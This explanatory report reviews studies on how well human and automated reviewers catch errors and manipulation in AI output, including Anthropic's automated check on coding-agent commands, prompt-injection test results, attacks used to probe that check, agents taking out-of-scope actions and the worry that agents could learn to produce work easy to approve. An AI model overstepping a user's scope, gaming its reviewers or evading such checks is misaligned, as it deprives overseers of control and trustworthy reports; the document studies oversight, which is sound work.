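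Financial incentives have not helped much in either setting. Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the AI's effect on them was not significantly different from its effect on the others.

Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' opinion. The benefit was about the same whether or not they also saw the AI's prediction. This modest gain came from information outside the image, much as the garage's records would give a reviewer information outside an inflated repair bill.

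## Do skill, warnings and closer watching help?

An organisation can try to improve human review by choosing more skilled reviewers, giving them more time, warning them that something may be wrong, or having them watch the AI while it works. Two recent experiments, one with programmers and one with manipulative websites, give some idea of how much each measure helps.

### Code that passes its checks but is wrong

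Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to supervise a coding agent as it wrote one function in each of six short tasks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

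In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the checks. One such function was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

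As with the inflated repair bill, the reviewer can't rely on something looking odd and has to think of the right test.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so an employer would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

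In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

### Skill helps, and time may

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at checking it than people who rarely did.

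Knowing the particular material may matter more than seniority or familiarity with AI. With the fake X-rays, too, bone and muscle specialists did better, but years of experience made no difference.

Skill only partly protects reviewers against wrong answers from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

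Another experiment in the same review more closely resembles a successful forgery, since a model that accepts a forgery doesn't flag it. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined images with and without an AI that marks suspicious areas. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but unlike the grading and emissions experiments, it also tested the same people without the AI.

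The evidence on whether spending more time helps is less clear. Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But someone who finds a defect then has to fix it and test the new version, which must account for some of the extra time. Participants also didn't catch more defects on the tasks that took them longer. They fixed 75% of the refund defects in an average of 6.1 minutes per task, but only 8% of the defects in a scheduling task that took them 8.7 minutes.

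Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher (out of five) on the task where they fixed the defect. A reviewer's sense of having been more careful than usual may therefore be some evidence of a better review, though finding a defect could also make people feel more thorough.

Monitoring reviewers' eye movements and heart rate was less useful, because neither reliably distinguished catches from misses. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how busy they looked might well reward those who miss defects.

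### How long does a warning last?

Dissanayake and colleagues used the visible failures to test whether people are more careful with an agent's next piece of work after seeing it get something wrong. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between.

This is weak evidence that a single success wipes out the effect of a warning. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from only six, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The 9% is also suspiciously low. If the warning simply wore off, the rate should return to about 39%, which is what participants fixed when the silent defect came before the visible failure in the same round of tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the six people may just have been weaker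 programmers.

Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often after a visible failure as without one. The paper puts the catch rate after a visible failure at 40%, but adding up the two groups gives 13 of 35, or 37%.

Learning about their own mistakes seems to have helped participants more. After three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked beyond the minimum about as often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases) but recognised the defect more often in the second. One participant who had expected to pass everything decided that there "might be a trap in the questions". However, every participant saw their results, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

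Radiologists also caught more tampered scans after researchers told them about the tampering, though they still missed most of it. All of these warnings were specific and recent. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes probably helps much less, because people quickly stop responding to a message they see every day.

### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

Dark patterns are design tricks, such as a box that is already ticked, that push website visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks themselves and to supervise an AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

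In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of the agent at work. They could pause it, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent's actions. Only about 11 people faced each trick in each condition, so one person's response changes a result by about nine percentage points.

| Trick | Fell for it alone | Fell for it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
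| Pre-selected setting that assumes consent | 67% | 20% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 55% | 18% |
| Extra item slipped into the shopping cart | 30% | 0% |
| Relevant information disguised as unimportant | 80% | 67% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 60% | 75% |
| Average of all 16 tricks | 28% | 15% |

Supervisors did better than people working alone on ten tricks, equally well on four and worse on two. (The text of the paper reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which apparently includes the ties.)

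Much of this improvement may be due to the agent rather than human oversight. The researchers chose Operator because it did best in an earlier test without supervision, where it avoided 11 of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants supervising the agent fell for those 11 tricks less than 2% of the time on average, and they would have had to interfere with the agent to do much worse. On the other five, they fell for the trick 46% of the time, compared with 67% for people working alone. They did better partly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

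Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One participant said of the products on offer, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and sometimes missing what the agent did. Thirteen had to guess why it had made a choice. Some were frustrated when it picked a product for them without asking.

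So participants avoided more manipulation while noticing less of it. That works as long as the agent is good at avoiding tricks. If a trick fools the agent without making it behave strangely, a supervisor who follows only the agent's path will probably miss it.

### What experienced developers do

Few developers seem to watch their agents this closely anyway. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers oversaw agents at four stages. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They occasionally watched the agent work, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

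Most developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small enough to check at the end. Developers who noticed an agent going wrong often found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

Reviewing the result took more effort than reviewing their own code, because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. Whenever the agent fixed one thing, they had to look at everything again in case it had changed something else. Most of them relied on shortcuts:

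- If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it.
- If the tests passed, they assumed the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and explanations for anything odd.
- In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent.

Each shortcut saves a lot of time and usually does no harm. But anyone using the second would miss every silent defect in the programming study, and the fourth leads people to do the least checking in areas they don't know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

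Not everyone worked this way. One developer approved every line of serious software because colleagues would ask him how it worked, and several were much more relaxed about prototypes. These accounts come from heavy users at well-resourced companies. Agents have taken on much longer tasks since 2025, so skipping live monitoring may be riskier now.

### Does reviewing erode the skill it needs?

If skill helps most, it matters whether reviewers can keep it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that they can't under current conditions, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. People learn to judge work by doing it. When a machine takes over the routine cases, they get less practice but must still handle the unusual ones, which need the most skill. *The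 oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any and may become less able to notice what is missing.

The best evidence on whether using AI weakens people's own skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of those they did without the AI. The study covered 1,443 procedures but had no control group, so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the decline.

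Two other studies found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced ones rose while they had the AI, but after adjustment it did not change significantly between the first period and the last. A Japanese team led by Okumura saw no decline over three years and more than 4,700 matched cases, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that it covered a single centre and that developers of the AI were among its authors.

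The Norwegian study is better designed than the Polish one because it was planned in advance and followed the same doctors after the AI was removed. But its margin of error for the experienced group allows a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies also measured different things. A large loss of skill therefore does not seem inevitable, but a moderate one remains possible.

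Experiments on learning also have mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, reports that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another trial, people who had access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when working without it. In trials with a total of 1,222 people, those who had used AI did worse once it was taken away, mainly if they had asked it for solutions rather than hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. The people who asked may have been weaker to start with.

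How people use the AI seems to explain part of the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, links signs that AI was replacing practice to slower growth in skill, except among those on elite competition rosters. Reviewers usually receive a finished solution, so their skills may also grow more slowly.

Still, nobody in these studies was a full-time reviewer. An endoscopist using AI still does the whole procedure, and a student using a chatbot is learning something new. A claims handler who only approves an AI's decisions gets less practice than either of them, so could lose more skill. But reading hundreds of claims is also a kind of practice. Researchers would need to measure the same reviewers' catch rate over months or years to find out.

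### Training, breaks and other proposals

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of measures to keep reviewers capable:

- Friction: reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Better-chosen decisions: the agent asks only when it needs human judgement, and presents related changes together.
- Monitoring: the employer tracks whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and plants known errors to see who catches them.
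- Training: reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn to recognise when their attention is fading.
- Scheduling: reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- Roles: reviewers know the subject, don't benefit from an approval and have no output targets that reward speed.

The authors didn't test any of these. The last group has some indirect support from the programming study, where people who knew Python better caught more. The authors argue that breaks, separate roles and planted errors should keep working even when a reviewer's judgement is failing, because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing the problem. This seems right for planted errors, which let the employer measure directly how many errors a reviewer catches. Breaks can restore attention, but they don't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to spot an error.

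They also acknowledge drawbacks. Users may dislike designs that make them rely less on the AI, and monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes. Some reviewers who know they are being timed may just wait before clicking.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also worry that if developers train agents on approvals from tired reviewers, the agents could learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

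Training is probably the most popular of these measures, but the evidence for it is thin. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. For some of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the rest. The course didn't make them immune to the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all 44 had taken it.

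Of these options, subject knowledge has the best measured support, though even the most skilled groups missed around half of the errors. Longer reviews are associated with more catches, but none of these experiments tested whether giving people extra time helps. A specific warning or feedback on recent misses can improve detection for a while, and costs much less than hiring experts. There is no measured evidence that general AI training alone raises the catch rate.

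## Does a second check, by a person or a machine, catch what the first missed?

If even skilled reviewers miss around half of the planted errors, an obvious remedy is to have somebody else check the same item. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss different things. Suppose each catches 40% of manipulated items. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 40% of the 60% that got past the first, and the pair's catch rate is:

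1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64, or 64%

If they miss exactly the same items, the second reviewer adds nothing and the rate stays at 40%. If they never catch the same item, it reaches 80%. All three cases follow from one formula:

H = h₁ + (1 − h₁) × h₂

H is the pair's catch rate and h₁ is the first reviewer's. h₂ is the second reviewer's catch rate on the items the first one missed, which may be much lower than the second reviewer's catch rate on all items.

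A second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of honest items and either can stop an item, two independent reviewers will wrongly stop 9.75% of them. Requiring both to object would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but it would also cut the catch rate to 16%, well below that of one reviewer alone.

### Why two reviewers miss the same items

Some forgeries are better than others. If half are crude and a reviewer catches 70% of those, while the other half are careful and a reviewer catches 10%, the reviewer catches 40% overall. Two reviewers working independently would catch 91% of the crude forgeries and 19% of the careful ones, or 55% overall. They would catch 64% if every forgery had the same 40% chance of being caught by each reviewer. If a forger sent only careful forgeries, the two reviewers would catch just 19% of them.

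The reviewers may also use the same interface. If it doesn't display the hidden text in a résumé, they will all miss it, no matter how many there are.

Two reviewers may also see the same AI answer. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes a setup where both radiologists see the software's marks while they read the mammogram. If the software marks nothing, it can mislead both. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept the checks more independent. Two radiologists read each mammogram, the software analysed it separately, and a case went to a joint meeting if either radiologist or the software rated it suspicious enough.

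Finally, each reviewer may rely on the other. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. In interviews about double-checking medicine doses, health workers have described feeling less responsible, skipping the second check when short of time, and deferring to senior colleagues.

### Two inspectors, with and without each other's marks

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether people put less effort into a check when someone else is also checking (social loafing). Sixty people searched 320 noisy images, similar to mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. Some participants worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but didn't see their partner's results.

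People working alone found 39.8% of the letters, so two of them working independently should find 64.9%. The pairs found 70.9% because their members each found more than people working alone, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Two independent inspectors with the pair members' own rates, 49.7% and 45.6%, would have found about 73%, so the pair members' misses overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance.

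This is about as good as a second check gets, partly because the task suited it. Several participants found each letter, so none was impossible to see, and many of the misses were probably lapses of attention. A second person is good at catching lapses, but a well-made forgery will fool both people for the same reason.

In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to show every letter in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Even so, when the marks stopped, they found 34% of the letters, about the same as people working alone (36%). With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in the share of letters found.

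Earlier research that Cymek reviews is less reassuring. In one experiment, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant, people who shared the job of checking an automated system each checked less than they would have alone, and in one of these experiments, pairs together checked no more of the system's decisions than a single person did. A reviewer who checks the output of a pipeline that is nearly always right is in a similar position to the person with the reliable colleague.

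### Double reading in breast screening

The largest body of evidence on second checks comes from breast screening. The European standard is for two people to read each mammogram and a third to settle any disagreement, while American clinics normally use one reader, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 breast cancer screenings in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's decision, and the clinic recalled a woman for further tests if either asked for it. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. Their recalls included 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer found, compared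 with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers.

Both radiologists missed another 168 cancers, most of which were found between one screening and the next. The first readers therefore missed 250 of 866 cancers, and the second readers caught 82 of those 250, or 33%. The first readers caught 71% of all the cancers. If the second readers were equally good and their misses were independent of the first readers', they should have caught about 178 of the 250.

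Some of the missed cancers were probably too small to see at the time of screening, or hadn't started to grow, so no reader could have caught them. The true rate for visible cancers is therefore higher than 33%, though nobody can say by how much. Insurers have the same difficulty with forgeries that leave no trace in the file.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't, among 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had seen no problem, the second asked for a recall in 2.3% of cases either way.

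The 2.3% figure is more relevant to fraud, because when the first reviewer misses a manipulated item, the second reviewer receives it marked as clean. In these clinics, a colleague's "nothing wrong" apparently didn't discourage second readers from objecting. That may be because about 95% of women get that verdict, so the second reader learns little from it.

The study found no clear difference in cancers detected between clinics that hid the first reader's decision from the second and clinics that didn't. Most of the clinics had chosen for themselves whether to hide it, so other differences between them could have affected the results. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it wasn't, though hiding it also led to more false alarms. The results may differ because Dutch clinics recalled every woman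 whose readers disagreed, while English clinics had a further reader or a group settle disagreements. Hiding the first decision seems a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it catches more is mixed.

### Crews who share an automated aid

A second person may add nothing if both people depend on the same machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

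In the first experiment, the aid announced most of the events that required a response but failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Students could evidently catch these events, but stopped looking for them when a machine was supposed to announce them.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews. On average, participants missed 1.9 of six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Telling people they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did showing the word "verify" beside each one. A short explanation of both kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

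The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so they were not full second reviewers. But a second reviewer in an office usually has other work too.

### Do people catch what an automated check misses?

In the experiment that showed 1,053 testers one dangerous command each, Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in a table of who caught what:

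| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of all commands, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the automated check missed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Adding the testers to the check raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

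The most likely explanation is that some commands look more dangerous than others. The check and the few testers who were paying attention both caught nearly all the obvious ones, and both had trouble with the rest. An employer who knew only the overall 13.6% would expect a person to add more than twice as much as these testers did.

The 5% is a rough estimate because it rests on six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the 116 misses came from a few commands shown to many testers, the result depends heavily on those commands.

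The testers saw every dangerous command, but a person reviewing commands after a working automated check would see only the dangerous ones it missed, scattered among thousands of harmless ones, and would know that a machine had already approved them all. These two differences would probably push the catch rate below 5%. But an expert reviewing a few high-stakes actions might catch far more than a paid tester.

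Letting the person overrule the check creates a different risk. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, or 85%. If a user could release every blocked command with one click and behaved as the testers did, the combined catch rate would drop from 89% to 13%. The 13% figure is too pessimistic, because the testers saw no warning. Someone who sees an occasional block with a reason attached will probably read the reason, though nobody has tested that.

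Claude Code partly avoids the problem. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A human check can add much more where the machine is weak. In the experiment with fake claim photos, AI models caught about 6% of the fakes from one image generator, while people caught nearly half but also flagged many real photos as fake. Whether to add a human check depends on what the machine misses.

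### Other tests of automated checks

An automated second check is more useful if whatever misled the agent can't also mislead the check. Anthropic therefore gives its check the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. This way, the agent's explanations can't sway the check in favor of a bad action, and an instruction hidden in a web page never reaches the check directly. The drawback is that the check can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent proposes canceling job abc123, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

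An early version used one model in two stages. The model first gave quick yes-or-no answers, which missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It then reviewed everything it had blocked, reasoning through each case before deciding. This second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, as usually happens when an action is blocked only if both checks flag it. The true miss rate may be higher than 17%, because the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

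In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could be a good second check in such cases, because they know what they meant, but they would need a clear question about the consequence rather than another command to approve.

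Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

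The separate set is the best part of this evidence because it shows that the check also improved against attacks Anthropic hadn't studied. The 7% is less informative because it includes attacks Anthropic used to improve the check. It also doesn't measure how well the new version holds up against an attacker who keeps trying.

Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm, against 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is weaker evidence, partly because users chose their own mode. Also, if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, that would lower the auto mode percentage without making anyone safer. The gap did persist at every level of severity.

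To test prompt injection, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no check, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been tuned to an older Claude model.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more useful for judging what a check can add. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time when OpenAI's automated reviewer was on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

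Automated checks can do much worse on ambiguous requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the checks in three coding agents approved most out-of-scope actions when users hadn't stated the limits, and far fewer when they had.

### AI models as judges of tampered research

Judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion is harder than checking a command, because commands are short and many dangerous ones follow familiar patterns. AI models increasingly judge experiments, and *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they notice sabotage. The researchers took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers, wrote each one up as a proposal, and made a second version with one serious flaw. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of the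 text. One kind of flaw let a method use information from the test data, and another gave one of the compared methods extra tuning.

The models saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. They scored a point only if they chose correctly when the versions were presented in both orders, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, largely because its answer often changed when the researchers swapped the order. The choice of model also mattered a great deal with the synthetic X-rays, where accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%.

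A reviewer in a real pipeline has no clean copy for comparison. When the models rated each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the original higher than the tampered version in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure only shows which version scored higher, so it isn't a catch rate. An organisation would still have to choose a cutoff score for rejecting proposals, and many flawed proposals might score above it.

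The models often noticed the relevant detail but drew the wrong conclusion. Some excused a flaw because the method was common in the field, or repeated the justification given in the tampered text. Others took extra detail as a sign of rigour. One model preferred a tampered proposal because the proposal openly disclosed an information leak, even though the leak made the experiment unsound. Someone could therefore mislead such a judge with a confident explanation and no hidden text.

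These scores may be somewhat too harsh. The researchers removed pairs that a group of models found easy. They also estimated, from a sample checked by graduate-level reviewers, that only 86% of the flaws were valid. Most of the rest were debatable choices. The reviewers knew that one version contained a planted flaw, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better than the models.

A second check by another company's model helps less than it would if the models made independent mistakes, because they often fail on the same pairs. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on average they were right on about 69% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on at most 53 pairs, but they all failed on 290. Human reviewers confirmed only 66% of the flaws they checked in this hardest group. If that rate held for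 the whole group, about 190 pairs would remain, still more than three times as many as independence predicts.

Asking a narrower question may help more. On 896 of the harder pairs, Ebadian and colleagues told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one of the designs contained a flaw, and both models did better. Naming the type of flaw improved their scores further. A second check for one specific problem, such as leaked test data, might therefore catch flaws that a general request for a verdict misses. But every pair in this test contained a planted flaw, so the test doesn't measure how many sound proposals a model would reject if told to expect a flaw.

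## How much checking is worth its cost?

An organisation could keep adding reviewers, and most of them would catch something. But each one costs money and delays honest customers. Reviewing an item is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

b × m × h × L > c + f × d

As in the earlier formula for what gets through, b is the base rate, m is the model's failure rate and h is the reviewer's catch rate. L is the loss from a manipulated item that gets through, c is the cost of a review, f is the false alarm rate and d is the cost of stopping a good item.

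In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 claims were manipulated and 10 of those fooled the model. Suppose each manipulated claim that gets through costs the insurer $20,000. A review costs $3, and the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of honest claims, at $20 each for phone calls and delay. Reviewing then costs about $3 + 0.05 × $20 = $4 per claim. A perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of 0.002 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $20 per claim, so the break-even catch rate is 4/20, or 20%.

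| Catch rate | Losses prevented | Cost of reviews and false alarms | Net result for 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 gain |
| 20% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 13.6% | $27,200 | $40,000 | $12,800 loss |

The last row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. An insurer whose reviewers did no better would save money by dropping the review if its only purpose were to catch manipulation.

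The answer changes a lot with the inputs. If 1% of claims are manipulated, the break-even catch rate falls to 4%. If each claim is for $250 worth of spoiled food, even a perfect reviewer saves an average of only 25 cents per claim, so a $3 review can't pay for itself by stopping forgeries. The review might still be worthwhile because it also catches honest mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

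False alarms can also cancel out a better catch rate. The people who judged claim photos caught 65.4% of the fakes but rejected 35.8% of the real ones. At these prices, their review would be worth about $2.90 per claim if they did as well on fakes that had fooled the model, compared with $4 for a reviewer who has a 40% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

By the same calculation, doubling the time spent on each claim costs an extra $3 per claim, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the catch rate by more than 15 percentage points.

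An average also understates the harm of a loss that could ruin the company. A firm that can't survive one $5 million fraud should pay more to prevent it than the formula gives.

### Placing checkpoints where they save time

An agent working through a long task could stop for approval after every step, only at the end, or a few times in between. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate the best places to stop.

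They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if he had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

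The calculation adds up the time this routine is likely to take. If all steps are alike, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = t_check + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × t_inspect + t_fix + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + T\*(m − 1)]

Here i is the last step the user has confirmed, j is the next checkpoint, and the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The four t values are the times needed to check a result, inspect one step, explain a correction and redo one step. T\* is the expected time from a given step onwards if all later checkpoints are placed optimally. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of no error is p^(j − i), and the chance that the first error comes at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p).

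The user always checks the last step, so the program starts there and works backwards, finding the best next checkpoint for each earlier step.

For example, suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of 10. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a checkpoint after step 5, it redoes four. But if the mistake is in step 9, that checkpoint saves no rework. The user has done one more check, and the only benefit is that they can start looking for the mistake at step 6 instead of step 1.

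Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. With checkpoints, people finished about 29% faster when the error came early and about 2% faster when it came in the middle, but they took 4.5% longer when it came late.

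The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The comparison seems to include only tasks with a planted error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no error, and extra checkpoints would only slow those down. The comparison was also with a single check at the end, so it supports adding a few checks to an agent that never asks for approval, but doesn't measure how much time people would save by no longer approving every command.

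The method works much better for accidental errors than for manipulation. It assumes that users recognise an error when they look at it, but in 5 of the 40 tasks in the first study, people failed to identify one. It also relies on estimates of how often each step goes wrong, but an attacker can interfere with a step that normally works, which is where the program is least likely to place a checkpoint.

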